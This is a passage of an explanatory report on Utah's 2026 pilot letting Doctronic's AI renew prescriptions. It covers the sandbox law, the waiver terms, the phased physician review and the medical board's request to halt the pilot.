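# Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilot and the medical board's call to halt it

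## What happened in Utah, and who is involved?

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an artificial intelligence system help renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology startup, and operates under a 12-month agreement in which the state waived some of its licensing rules for this company and task only. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the state refused the next day. The dispute drew some press coverage that spring, and in July the Associated Press (AP) covered it for a national audience in Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

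Utah's agreement divides the pilot into three phases. In Phase One, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, as state officials told the board in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). By the last phase, the software would send renewals to pharmacies on its own, and physicians would check only a sample afterwards. The pilot was in Phase One when the board wrote its letter. It was still in that phase about seven months after the launch, when Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company still had "doctors in the loop." By the state's account, then, no patient had yet received a medicine through the pilot without a physician's approval. Some of the coverage gave readers the wrong idea about this. Constantin's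 *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026), on the technology site The Next Web, opens under the headline "Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor," which fairly describes what Utah authorized but not what the software was doing at the time.

The state was partly responsible for the confusion. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, described the platform as autonomous and Doctronic as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills." It did not mention that a physician would approve each refill at first.

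### Renewals, refills and the people who may authorize them

Strictly speaking, a refill is a further supply that a prescriber has already approved. For example, a doctor might prescribe 90 tablets of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, with three refills, and the pharmacy can then dispense each refill without going back to the doctor. A renewal is a new authorization to keep taking the same medicine after the refills have run out or the prescription has expired.

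Doctronic's software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the medicine is on a fixed list of about 190. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change the treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Almost everyone in the dispute calls these renewals "refills", including the board, the AP and Doctronic in its proposal to the state. That proposal is part of the signed contract, which the state has posted as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

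The proposal also describes how renewals tend to go wrong now. A patient asks the pharmacy for a refill without realizing that the prescription has expired. The pharmacist then has to contact the prescriber's office for a new one while the patient waits, possibly without medicine. Doctronic adds that clinicians often grant these requests with no patient contact or after a standard set of questions, and it treats the work as largely administrative. The board sees each renewal as a new clinical decision, and this disagreement underlies most of what the two sides have since said to each other.

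State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. According to Doctronic's proposal, Utah's legislature has in recent years extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants to reduce the load on doctors. Software has no license, so Doctronic could not legally authorize a renewal until the state agreed not to enforce certain rules against it.

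Those rules are state rules because states have long licensed medical practitioners and decided what each profession may do. The federal government regulates medical products, such as drugs and devices, mainly through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, cited the state's authority over scope of practice and professional conduct when he explained the pilot to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication.

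A program that renews prescriptions doesn't fit neatly under either state or FDA regulation, because it is a product doing a licensed person's job. Perrone reported that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. Some experts believe it has crossed into the FDA's jurisdiction. The executives would not tell the AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its agreements affect only Utah's own professional rules, not the FDA's jurisdiction.

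Members of a profession help regulate it through a state licensing board. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for May 21 show its routine work. Between discussions of AI, the members interviewed clinicians on probation, approved their practice plans and supervisors, and heard who had failed an audit of continuing education. They found one doctor out of compliance and voted to support suspending his license. The vote was advisory because a state agency has authority over the license.

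### The parties

Doctronic has offered its services to the public since September 2023. Its founders and co-chief executives are Pavelle, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam Oskowitz, a physician. Its main product is a free chatbot for health questions, which is anonymous by default. Users who want a doctor can pay $39 for a video visit with one from the company's network, which, according to the proposal, included more than 100 physicians in Utah alone. The chatbot had handled over 14 million conversations by the company's count when Doctronic applied to the state. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company approached Utah partly because the state had the "most mature AI sandbox." Beyond renewals, he foresees AI taking over routine work such as ordering tests and analyzing the results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients.

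Doctronic's own physicians check the software's work in Phase One and take over the cases it hands off.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, or AI office, runs the pilot. The state legislature created the office in 2024 and gave it authority over a regulatory sandbox, which temporarily relaxes certain rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. Boyd, the office's director, holds a doctorate but is not a physician. Before Doctronic, the office had made similar agreements with ElizaChat, a mental health service, and Dentacor, a dental company. According to Perrone, the renewal program is overseen by a panel of five AI specialists, none of whom is a doctor. State officials respond that several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and that the office adopted many of their suggested changes.

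The AI office can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces it agrees. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), which issues licenses in medicine and many other occupations. Its director, Mark Steinagel, signed the agreement alongside Boyd and Pavelle.

The fourth party is the Medical Licensing Board. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for March 19 list nine physicians, three physician assistants and two members of the public. Alan Smith, a family physician and pharmacist, chairs the board. Eight of the physicians and all three physician assistants signed the April letter, but neither public member did.

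All three public bodies belong to the Department of Commerce, led by executive director Margaret Woolley Busse. The board advises DOPL, whose director had already signed the agreement the board wanted to halt and later signed the refusal of its request.

### From the agreement to the national news

- October 23–24, 2025: Boyd and Pavelle signed the agreement on the first day and Steinagel on the second. Its 12 months began then, more than ten weeks before the public heard of it.

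- December 2025: The service went live, according to Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper.

- January 6, 2026: The Department of Commerce and Doctronic announced the pilot. The board's letter later gave this as the date of the agreement itself.

- March 19: Boyd attended the board's meeting. By the state's account, he told the members about the medical review before launch and the physician check on each renewal.

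- April 20: The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the AI office, recommending that the state suspend the program immediately "pending further discussion." The signatories complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was in use.

- April 21: Steinagel and Boyd replied that they would not suspend the pilot at this time, because a physician was still reviewing every decision. They described the board's role as advisory and invited it to review the data with them.

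- April 28: The letter reached the press, in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) and in Cabrera's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026). Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic was taking part in the process "as designed," with physicians overseeing every prescription in the first phase.

- May 6: The AI office issued a memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), on whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's electronic health record, the file that a regular provider keeps.

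- May 21: With Busse, Steinagel and Boyd attending, the board voted unanimously to ratify its letter. State officials had objected in April that its members drew the letter up outside a public meeting. The board also voted to hold a joint meeting with the AI office on how to regulate such pilots safely, and the two public members explained why they had not signed.

- July 6: The AP published its report.

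The AP story presented the pilot as a test of several wider questions, including whether doctors should be able to veto AI in medicine. Smith, who said he was speaking only for himself, paraphrased the state's message to the board as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the AP that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that is not human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he thinks the state should have asked for data on renewals before the launch.

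The board's letter is dated April 20. The report mistakenly places it in March, perhaps through confusion with the meeting Boyd attended. According to the report, human doctors were still reviewing every order, but the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. This gave the board's request some urgency even though Phase One was still running.

Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the board and the AI office had since formed a joint working group, and the office now says it takes new clinical proposals to the group for comment. It is unclear whether the pilot will continue. Its first 12 months ended in October 2026, and as of November 25, the office's FAQ page said the office would decide on any continuation but did not report a decision. Meanwhile, the office had expanded its work with other companies. In early October, a Utah health care company announced that it had state authorization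 for a new pilot, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) covered two days later.

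## How did Utah make it lawful for software to renew a prescription?

Utah used a 2024 statute that allows the state to set rules aside for one company for a limited time. Under the resulting agreement, DOPL promised not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the terms. Utah did not license Doctronic's software or change the general rule that only licensed people may prescribe.

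### The 2024 law

The statute is the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), usually called SB 149. Much of it makes businesses answerable for their AI. A company accused of breaking Utah's consumer protection laws cannot argue in its defense that a generative AI system committed the violation. Anyone who provides the services of a licensed occupation must tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. A company that uses AI to provide those services must also meet the occupation's licensing requirements.

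The way around those requirements lies in another part of the law, which created the AI office and its Learning Laboratory, Utah's name for the regulatory sandbox. The laboratory exists to study the risks and benefits of AI, encourage its use, find out whether current regulations work and recommend new legislation. Any company that uses or wants to use AI in Utah can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), it must show that:

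- it has the technical expertise to use the product responsibly;
- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
- the product offers "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks" from relaxed enforcement;
- it has an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks;
- the test is suitably limited in scale, scope and length.

An applicant therefore needs a plausible case that its product will do more good than harm, but does not have to prove this beforehand. The office needs the enforcing agency's signature and may also consult outside experts, but the law does not require a licensing board's consent.

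In principle, an agreement can cover any state rule that stands in a product's way, as there is no fixed list of rules that the office may waive. But the 2024 text was vague about how far a waiver could go. It defined regulatory mitigation as terms on restitution to users, time to correct violations before penalties, reduced fines and other terms "tailored to identified issues" of the technology. Elsewhere it implied that an agreement could waive legal requirements altogether. The parties signed Doctronic's agreement under this wording.

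The Utah Legislature clarified the point while the pilot was running, in *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or HB 320, which took effect on May 6, 2026. The bill defines an agreement as one that permits the use of AI "despite a law or rule that might impede" it. It also requires the office to audit participants regularly, but it repealed a section that required companies to report incidents of consumer harm immediately. Reporting now depends on the office's rules and the terms of each agreement.

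The office's first agreement, with the mental health company ElizaChat in December 2024, was much more cautious. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, ElizaChat got 30 days to correct any instance in which its app had a conversation that requires a therapist's license. The app was still not supposed to have those conversations. Doctronic, by contrast, obtained relief for doing licensed work. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, called the pilot "a significant departure from traditional state medical practice controls."

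### What Schedule A permits

The waiver is in Schedule A, an attachment to the contract posted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Its first clause allows Doctronic's AI to tell a Utah-licensed pharmacist to renew a prescription if the patient lives in Utah and the system has verified the original prescription.

In the next clause, DOPL agrees to take no action over "unlawful conduct" when Doctronic's AI authorizes renewals as the company's proposal describes. The relevant law, the Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2026), forbids practicing a licensed profession without a license, employing someone else to do so, or issuing prescriptions without the authority a license confers. The clause also covers a Utah Administrative Code rule against practicing through a business that lacks the proper license.

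This is weaker protection than a license would be. Only DOPL has promised to refrain from enforcement, and the agreement preserves the legal remedies of every other part of the state government. That could matter because unlicensed practice can be a crime. DOPL's rules, for example, describe continuing to practice on an expired license as a criminal offense. If a prosecutor brought a charge, Doctronic could presumably point to the permission in the first clause, but the contract does not address this possibility.

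Every renewal goes out under the name of a licensed physician, the "named prescriber." A doctor who lent their name to software in this way would ordinarily risk discipline, because Utah forbids professionals to let others use their authority to practice. It also forbids them to issue a prescription, or help issue one, without first getting enough information to establish a diagnosis and rule out dangers. Schedule A protects clinicians who work for Doctronic from enforcement of these rules, and of similar rules specific to physicians, nurses, physician assistants and several other professions. The protection applies only if the clinician serves solely as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

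The shield would therefore not cover a doctor who phones the patient. The wording also seems to exclude the doctors who review renewals in Phase One, since they decide whether each one goes ahead. If so, the shield matters mostly in the later phases, when the software would act before any doctor reviewed the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals in its clinical pilots are "untouched." The standards still exist, but DOPL has agreed not to enforce some of them against Doctronic's named prescribers.

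Utah regulates remote care through the Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* (2023). Schedule A treats Doctronic's software as a telehealth provider but relaxes several of the duties such providers have.

| Duty of a telehealth provider | How it applies to Doctronic's software |
|---|---|
| Establish a relationship with the patient and share the provider's license and credentials | Satisfied if the software follows the workflow in Doctronic's proposal |
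| Obtain the patient's history, establish a diagnosis and check for contraindications before prescribing | Satisfied in the same way |
| Do not prescribe solely on the basis of an online questionnaire, an email or a history supplied by the patient | Satisfied in the same way |
| Know what medical and emergency services exist near the patient | Satisfied if the software follows the proposal's rules for escalation to a physician |
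| Create and keep medical records and make them available to the patient | Waived |
| Hold an active license in good standing | Waived |
| Meet the same standards of practice as in traditional care | Still applies |
| Be available for follow-up care | Still applies |
| Send a record or report to the patient's regular provider within two weeks, unless the patient objects | Still applies |

The ban on prescribing from a questionnaire alone is an important safeguard in ordinary telehealth, where the provider may never have met the patient. In the pilot, following the agreed workflow counts as compliance, so how well the ban protects patients depends on that workflow. Oddly, the software does not have to keep medical records for patients but must still ensure that a regular provider receives a record or report, and Schedule A does not explain how these two terms fit together.

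DOPL also agreed not to enforce its own, more detailed telehealth rule if the software meets these obligations. That rule covers matters such as informed consent, identity checks and the patient's freedom to choose a pharmacy. The contract sets its own requirements for some of these matters.

The remaining clauses limit the waiver, which does not cover Doctronic's other services, such as its chatbot and video visits. The software may renew only medicines on the fixed list, or formulary. Any health care provider who deals directly with a Utah patient by telehealth must be licensed.

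### What Doctronic still has to do

Doctronic remains subject to every law that the agreement does not expressly waive, including federal law and all privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws. It must obtain any permits it needs from other agencies, including federal ones. Patients keep any right they have to sue, and Doctronic must protect the AI office and DOPL from the cost of claims arising from its work. The National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026) described agreements of this type as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability."

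The contract itself requires Doctronic to follow government security policies as if it were a government body. It also bars the company from selling users' information or using it for advertising, even after removing anything that identifies them.

Before the software discusses a renewal, the patient must see and acknowledge a notice. The notice must include Doctronic's name and contact details, a statement that the patient is dealing with generative AI, a description of exactly how the company will use and share the patient's information, and instructions for complaining to the AI office.

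Doctronic must then report to the office every month. It must give the number of renewals the AI accepted and denied, the number of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each. The reports must also include complaints, trends the company's physicians noticed, and a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases with personal details removed. Separately, the company must report any harm to a patient's health from a renewal once it learns of it, but the contract sets no deadline.

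The office has applied these terms flexibly. It had received two monthly reports after about three months of live service and found them in "substantial compliance" with the contract, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page on the pilot. The two sides had agreed to focus on the main safety measures first and collect data on economic and public health effects later. That order is reasonable for a safety test, but it delays evidence of benefit, which is part of the case for granting a waiver.

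A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end. It must cover any lawsuits, complaints and harm to users. If the agreement expired on schedule in late October 2026, the deadline fell in late November.

Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising, the media or promotional material without the office's written approval. Under the statute, an agreement is not a state endorsement. The Department of Commerce made this less clear to the public by announcing the pilot as a "groundbreaking partnership" with the company.

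### How the agreement can end

Either the AI office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic loses its protection as soon as the other side receives notice. The contract does not give DOPL the same right, even though the waiver needed DOPL's signature to take effect. Under the statute, a company has no property right in taking part, so it would find it hard to challenge its removal. The state could thus have granted the board's request in April without proving that anything had gone wrong.

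The procedure for breaches is slower. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the company cannot produce an adequate plan, the agreement becomes void and DOPL may enforce the licensing rules as usual. The office can also give written approval for changes to Doctronic's proposal after consulting DOPL, so it can tighten the safeguards without ending the pilot.

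Otherwise the agreement runs its full 12 months. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months at least 30 days before the end, and the office had to decide before the first term ended. HB 320 now allows two extensions, so Doctronic could in theory continue until October 2028, though the contract would presumably need amending first.

After that, the software could keep authorizing renewals only if the law changed. The AI office cannot change the law, but it reports its agreements and findings to a legislative committee before November 30 each year and recommends legislation. The legislature can then amend the law, or the responsible agency can amend its own rules.

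### Should a state test first and legislate later?

The main argument for a sandbox is that lawmakers need evidence before they write permanent rules and cannot get it while existing rules forbid the product. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive that regulators are in "real danger" of getting stuck because regulation moves slowly. He wanted companies to proceed without waiting years for the government, while his office still managed the risks to the public. The office also argues in its FAQ that most of Utah's rules predate the technology, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent.

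This argument is strongest if the state waits for the evidence. The office's record is too short to show whether the state will. The office lists a 2025 law on mental health chatbots among the legislation it has supported, but it signed the ElizaChat agreement only in December 2024, so that pilot had little time to inform the law.

Opponents reply that a waiver exposes patients to the product before anyone has shown it is safe. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk "any time clinical decisions are made without appropriate physician oversight." Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects more broadly that companies propose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and deploy the product on a promise to study it later. Generative AI can do well on exams and still invent facts, tell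 users what they want to hear, or behave unpredictably in practice. He thinks developers should have to measure those risks before patients encounter them.

Bressman would prefer a form of licensing for AI, with national standards for entry and continued monitoring. He compares the present to American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how uneven medical schools were and led to common standards of training. He points out that states still issue medical licenses, but they rely on fairly consistent requirements that national bodies oversee.

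Phase One partly meets his objection, because a physician approves each renewal and the state can compare the software's decisions with the physician's before letting the software act alone. But the statute did not require Doctronic to show beforehand that its software handled renewals safely, and the study the company attached to its proposal examined urgent-care visits rather than renewals.

The two sides also disagree about who is competent to judge the results. The office replies that companies may only propose benchmarks, which it and the licensing agency must approve with advice from clinicians. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article, argued that the FDA, not a commerce department, should set the rules. An official from the AI office had already defended the arrangement in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory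 relief program*, saying that the Department of Commerce "draws and redraws those lines all the time" and that deciding when to move them is its "core expertise." That fairly describes how Utah extended prescribing to nurse practitioners and pharmacists, but the state could rely on their established training and examinations, and no comparable standard yet exists for software.

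## How does the system handle a renewal, and when does a doctor look at it?

Doctronic's software confirms who the patient is and what they have been taking, asks them about the medicine, and either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. In Phase One, a doctor checks every recommended renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In later phases, the renewal would go to the pharmacy first, and a doctor would review it afterwards, if at all.

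The renewal steps come from Schedule B of the contract, which is the company's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Ruth, an invented patient used here as an example, is 61, lives in rural Utah and has taken 10 milligrams of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure for six years. She has used her last refill, and her doctor has no appointments available for five weeks.

### From the first login to the pharmacy

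Ruth opens Doctronic's website, creates a free account and acknowledges the notice that she is dealing with AI. She then proves her identity through an outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me. The check must meet IAL2, a federal standard for confirming identity remotely. It is also meant to stop one person from collecting extra medicine through several accounts.

Next, Ruth photographs her pill bottle or an old label showing the drug, the dose and the prescribing details. The software reads the image and compares the name on it with her verified identity. If the names don't match, for example because Ruth has remarried and the bottle carries her former surname, the request ends and she gets a message saying that the software cannot help, with an email address for technical support. An unreadable photo has the same result. Under Schedule B, these cases do not go to a doctor, so the physicians'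 reviews may not show how often the software rejects people with valid prescriptions.

If the name matches, the software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, the national network that holds records of prescriptions sent and dispensed. Suppose Ruth's doctor raised her dose to 20 milligrams last month and sent the pharmacy a new prescription, but she photographed the old bottle. The software should find the newer prescription and pass the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. If the doctor had only told Ruth over the phone to take two tablets instead of one, Surescripts would have no record of the change, and only Ruth's answers could reveal it.

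Those answers come in the interview, which covers eight topics. The proposal lists the topics but not the questions, so the details about lisinopril here are only examples:

1. The medicine: its exact name and dose, and how and when Ruth takes it.
2. The reason for it: high blood pressure in her case, though the formulary also lists heart failure for lisinopril.
3. Whether it is working, which she might judge from readings at home.
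4. Side effects, such as the dry cough that lisinopril often causes.
5. Interactions with her other medicines and supplements, such as ibuprofen or potassium.
6. Recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests her treatment calls for.
7. Allergies, including new ones.
8. Symptoms related to the drug or to her condition, such as dizziness.

Doctronic says this mirrors how a licensed physician would decide. But most of the information comes from Ruth. The software can compare her list of medicines with Surescripts, but it cannot take her blood pressure, and the signed workflow has no step for getting her test results.

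The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed to narrow this gap in its May memorandum. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would recommend that she either let it retrieve her health record or book a free telehealth appointment. If she declined both, the company would record why.

After the interview, the software applies clinical guidelines and recommends a renewal if Ruth's answers raise no concern. If she reports that her lips swelled last week, which can be a sign of a rare but dangerous reaction to lisinopril, the software should escalate the case to a doctor. Schedule B calls for escalation when a case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds," when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a problem with the medicine. It doesn't give the thresholds, so it is harder to predict what the software would do about a mild cough. Patients whose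 requests the software doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician, according to Medical Economics (2026).

Once a Doctronic physician approves the renewal, the prescription goes to the pharmacy Ruth chose. Her own doctor gets no alert. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive that the company leaves it to patients to tell their regular doctors, but that it sends its renewal data to Surescripts, where any connected health record system can retrieve it. Doctronic may see this as meeting its duty under Schedule A to send the regular provider a record or report. But Ruth's doctor would learn of the renewal only by checking her medication history or hearing about it from her.

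### Which medicines, for how long and at what price

The formulary attached to the contract has 192 entries in nine classes. More than 40 are cardiovascular medicines, including lisinopril. The list also covers antidepressants, birth control, diabetes tablets, inhalers and eye drops, as well as products often available without a prescription, such as ibuprofen, melatonin and vitamin E. State officials told the board that the pilot serves patients with chronic conditions, but a few entries are cough and cold remedies. The list gives one or two conditions for each medicine but does not give permitted doses.

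Besides controlled substances, the formulary excludes injectables, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and short courses of antibiotics, according to the AI office's memorandum. Doctors and pharmacists from outside the company reviewed the list before launch, and the state removed several higher-risk medicines on their advice. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards have since criticized some of the remaining drugs, and the state has removed two more, butalbital and flecainide. Pavelle described the initial list to Fierce Healthcare as "very conservative." He hopes to add medicines once the system has proved safe, possibly including GLP-1 injectables for diabetes and weight loss.

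A patient can get only a limited number of these 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals before she must see a Utah-licensed clinician, in person or by telehealth. The contract does not specify the limit and leaves it to the accepted standard of care for each medicine. For someone in Ruth's position, two 90-day renewals would mean about six months without an appointment, and four would mean about a year.

Doctronic charged $4 per renewal when Medical Economics reported on the launch in January. The company said the fee covered verifying identities and retrieving medical records while the program was getting started. Its executives expected the price to fall and thought insurance or a cheap annual membership might eventually cover it. The fee seems to conflict with Schedule B, in which Doctronic promised to verify identities and prescriptions at no charge to users.

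### How patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor

Ruth can ask for a physician at any point, even if the software has not escalated her case, and Doctronic must show her that option throughout the process. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that patients in its clinical pilots do not have to give a reason. The office also says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. Escalations still cost Doctronic money, because one of its doctors has to handle each case and the video visit is free to the patient.

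Doctronic must also mark each renewal as coming from an AI system and give pharmacists a direct way to reach its physicians, who must hold Utah licenses. A pharmacist who doubts that Ruth should still be taking lisinopril can send the renewal to one of these physicians. On request, Doctronic can also provide the original prescriber's details.

This safeguard would become more important in Phases Two and Three, when the pharmacist would usually be the only health professional to see a renewal before the patient received the medicine. The AI office does not appear to expect pharmacists to do more, and says it designs the pilots to change their work as little as possible.

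### The three phases

Schedule B sets the phases by number of patients rather than by date.

| | Phase One | Phase Two | Phase Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, under the signed contract | First 250 | Next 1,000 | Everyone after that |
| Physician review | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Every decision, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Benchmarks | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement between the AI and physicians; successful transmission to pharmacies | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician | The same, plus patient satisfaction and time from request to transmission |

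In the first two phases, the reviewing physicians judge whether each decision was appropriate, whether the software took an accurate history, and how well it screened for interactions and assessed symptoms. The Utah Department of Commerce told the board in April that when a physician disagrees with the software, reviewers also rate the risk the disagreement posed to the patient. Phase Three adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of clinical outcomes.

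The largest change for a patient comes at the start of Phase Two. A doctor would still read Ruth's case, but she might already have the tablets. State officials told the board that this review would happen soon after the software issued the prescription. Schedule B sets no deadline for it and no procedure for recalling a renewal the reviewer thinks was wrong. On its page about the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says only that Doctronic's doctors will follow up with individual patients as needed.

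Fierce Healthcare reported that the company checks only 10% of cases in Phase Two. But the contract requires review of every case at that stage, and the 10% figure probably belongs to Phase Three.

Doctors' sampling in Phase Three could reveal common errors but might miss rare ones for some time. Suppose the software handled 1,000 renewals in a month and made five serious mistakes. A random 5% sample would have about a 23% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about a 41% chance. Doctronic also promises that a language model will review every conversation for quality and safety, and that its automated monitoring system will raise alerts about invented medical claims, dangerous interactions and signs that a patient is getting worse. This would cover far more cases than doctors could, but Doctronic built both the monitoring system and the software it monitors.

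### 250 patients, or 250 in each drug class?

Sources differ on the threshold for leaving Phase One. The signed contract sets it at 250 total patients, but Medical Economics reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. A Department of Commerce spokesperson told the medical news site MedPage Today much the same in April, according to a copy of the article on the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

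The AI office's FAQ largely settles which rule applies now. It says that the office changed the agreement, and that each group of medicines now advances separately once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The FAQ gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the signed agreement counts patients, and one patient may renew several medicines.

The FAQ does not date the change. State of Utah minutes show that Boyd went through updates to the pilot with the medical board in June. His slides, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list third-party validation of the company's data, better requirements on health records and the removal of one drug, but not a new threshold. The state may have amended the agreement after that meeting, or Doctronic and the state may have followed the stricter rule from the start and written it down later.

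The new rule could lengthen Phase One considerably. If the groups are the nine classes in the formulary, physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before all nine could leave Phase One. The most commonly renewed groups would probably advance first, so the software might send Ruth's lisinopril straight to the pharmacy while a doctor still had to approve each antidepressant first.

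A group can still contain very different medicines, as the cardiovascular class does, from common cholesterol tablets to drugs for heart failure. If patients mostly renewed the common ones, the class could reach 250 reviewed cases with few or none for some of the others. The FAQ also does not specify whether the 1,000 patients in Phase Two are now counted for each group or across the whole pilot.

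### What counts as passing

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no pass marks. Agreement between the software and physicians is one Phase One benchmark, but Schedule B gives no minimum rate. Another benchmark is the share of requests the AI approves, and it is unclear whether a higher share is better. A high share might mean that most patients had simple requests or that the software was too lenient.

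The AI office's FAQ describes a stricter system, in which a tool in one of its clinical pilots ordinarily has to reach "a numeric agreement rate" with the clinicians who check it and cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. The published contract with Doctronic does not contain such a number, though the office may have agreed on one elsewhere. Schedule B does require Doctronic to share its benchmark results with the medical board, so the board should be able to see the figures behind any decision to advance.

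If reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by a common statistical rule of thumb. After 1,000 cases without a serious error, the upper limit would be about 0.3%. These figures assume that later requests resemble the reviewed ones and that the software stays the same. Doctronic plans to keep updating the software, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests where physicians had found it too cautious. The contract does not require a new round of advance review after such a change.

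### Where the pilot stood in December 2026

The AI office must approve the move to Phase Two, according to the FAQ, and state officials told the board in April that Doctronic would first have to show consistent safety. Schedule B does not mention the approval and reads as if the patient count alone would trigger the change.

The last public confirmation that the pilot was in Phase One came in Pavelle's interview with Fierce Healthcare in about August. By early December, neither the office nor the company appears to have announced a move to Phase Two for the whole pilot or any group of medicines.

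It is also unclear whether the pilot still has legal protection, because as of late November the office had not reported a decision on extending the agreement beyond October.

If the office granted no extension, DOPL's promise not to enforce the licensing rules has expired, and the software can no longer authorize renewals in Utah. Doctronic's physicians could presumably still renew prescriptions themselves with the software's help, but they would have to follow the ordinary telehealth rules, including the ban on prescribing from an online questionnaire alone.

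## Why did the medical board ask for a halt, and why did the state refuse?

The board asked for a halt because its members believed that every renewal needs a clinician's judgment and that the state should have consulted them before the launch. The state refused mainly because a doctor was still approving each renewal. That was a good reason to think patients were not in danger in April, but it did not settle whether software should eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, which worries most of the pilot's critics.

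### What the board wrote

In the Utah Medical Licensing Board's letter of April 20, the signatories argued that licensed practitioners should handle renewals because each one requires someone to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the medicine still works. Otherwise, they wrote, patients could spend "months or years" on outdated treatment. They wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal like this pilot before it starts. They also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

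The signatories wanted the pilot suspended immediately, but they supported the legislature's wish to explore medical AI and hoped to work with the AI office on using it safely.

In their letter, the board members did not name a drug that concerned them or a patient who had been harmed, and they did not explain what would have to change before the pilot could resume. They also did not mention that physicians were reviewing every renewal, although by the state's account Boyd had told them so a month earlier. These omissions made the letter easier to rebut. The Department of Commerce said the board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions," according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

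At the March meeting, KUER reported, some board members questioned particular medicines on the formulary, and several said that renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient was essentially practicing medicine without a license. They also worried about liability. Boyd told them that individual physicians could not opt out, because the service deals directly with consumers and the choice belongs to the patient. Smith said he was afraid that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths."

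The signatories were eight physicians and three physician assistants. Physician assistants can also prescribe in Utah, so all 11 were writing about decisions their own professions make. Spencer Pierson was the only physician on the board who did not sign. Axios incorrectly referred to "the 11 doctors on the board," and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* incorrectly described all 14 members as physicians.

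### Does every renewal need a clinician?

In the Utah Department of Commerce's April 21 reply, Steinagel and Boyd took the board's main worry to be that the software would authorize renewals without clinical oversight. They answered that a licensed physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They also pointed to the software's interview, which covers the matters the board had listed, to the escalation of complicated cases and to the limit on successive renewals.

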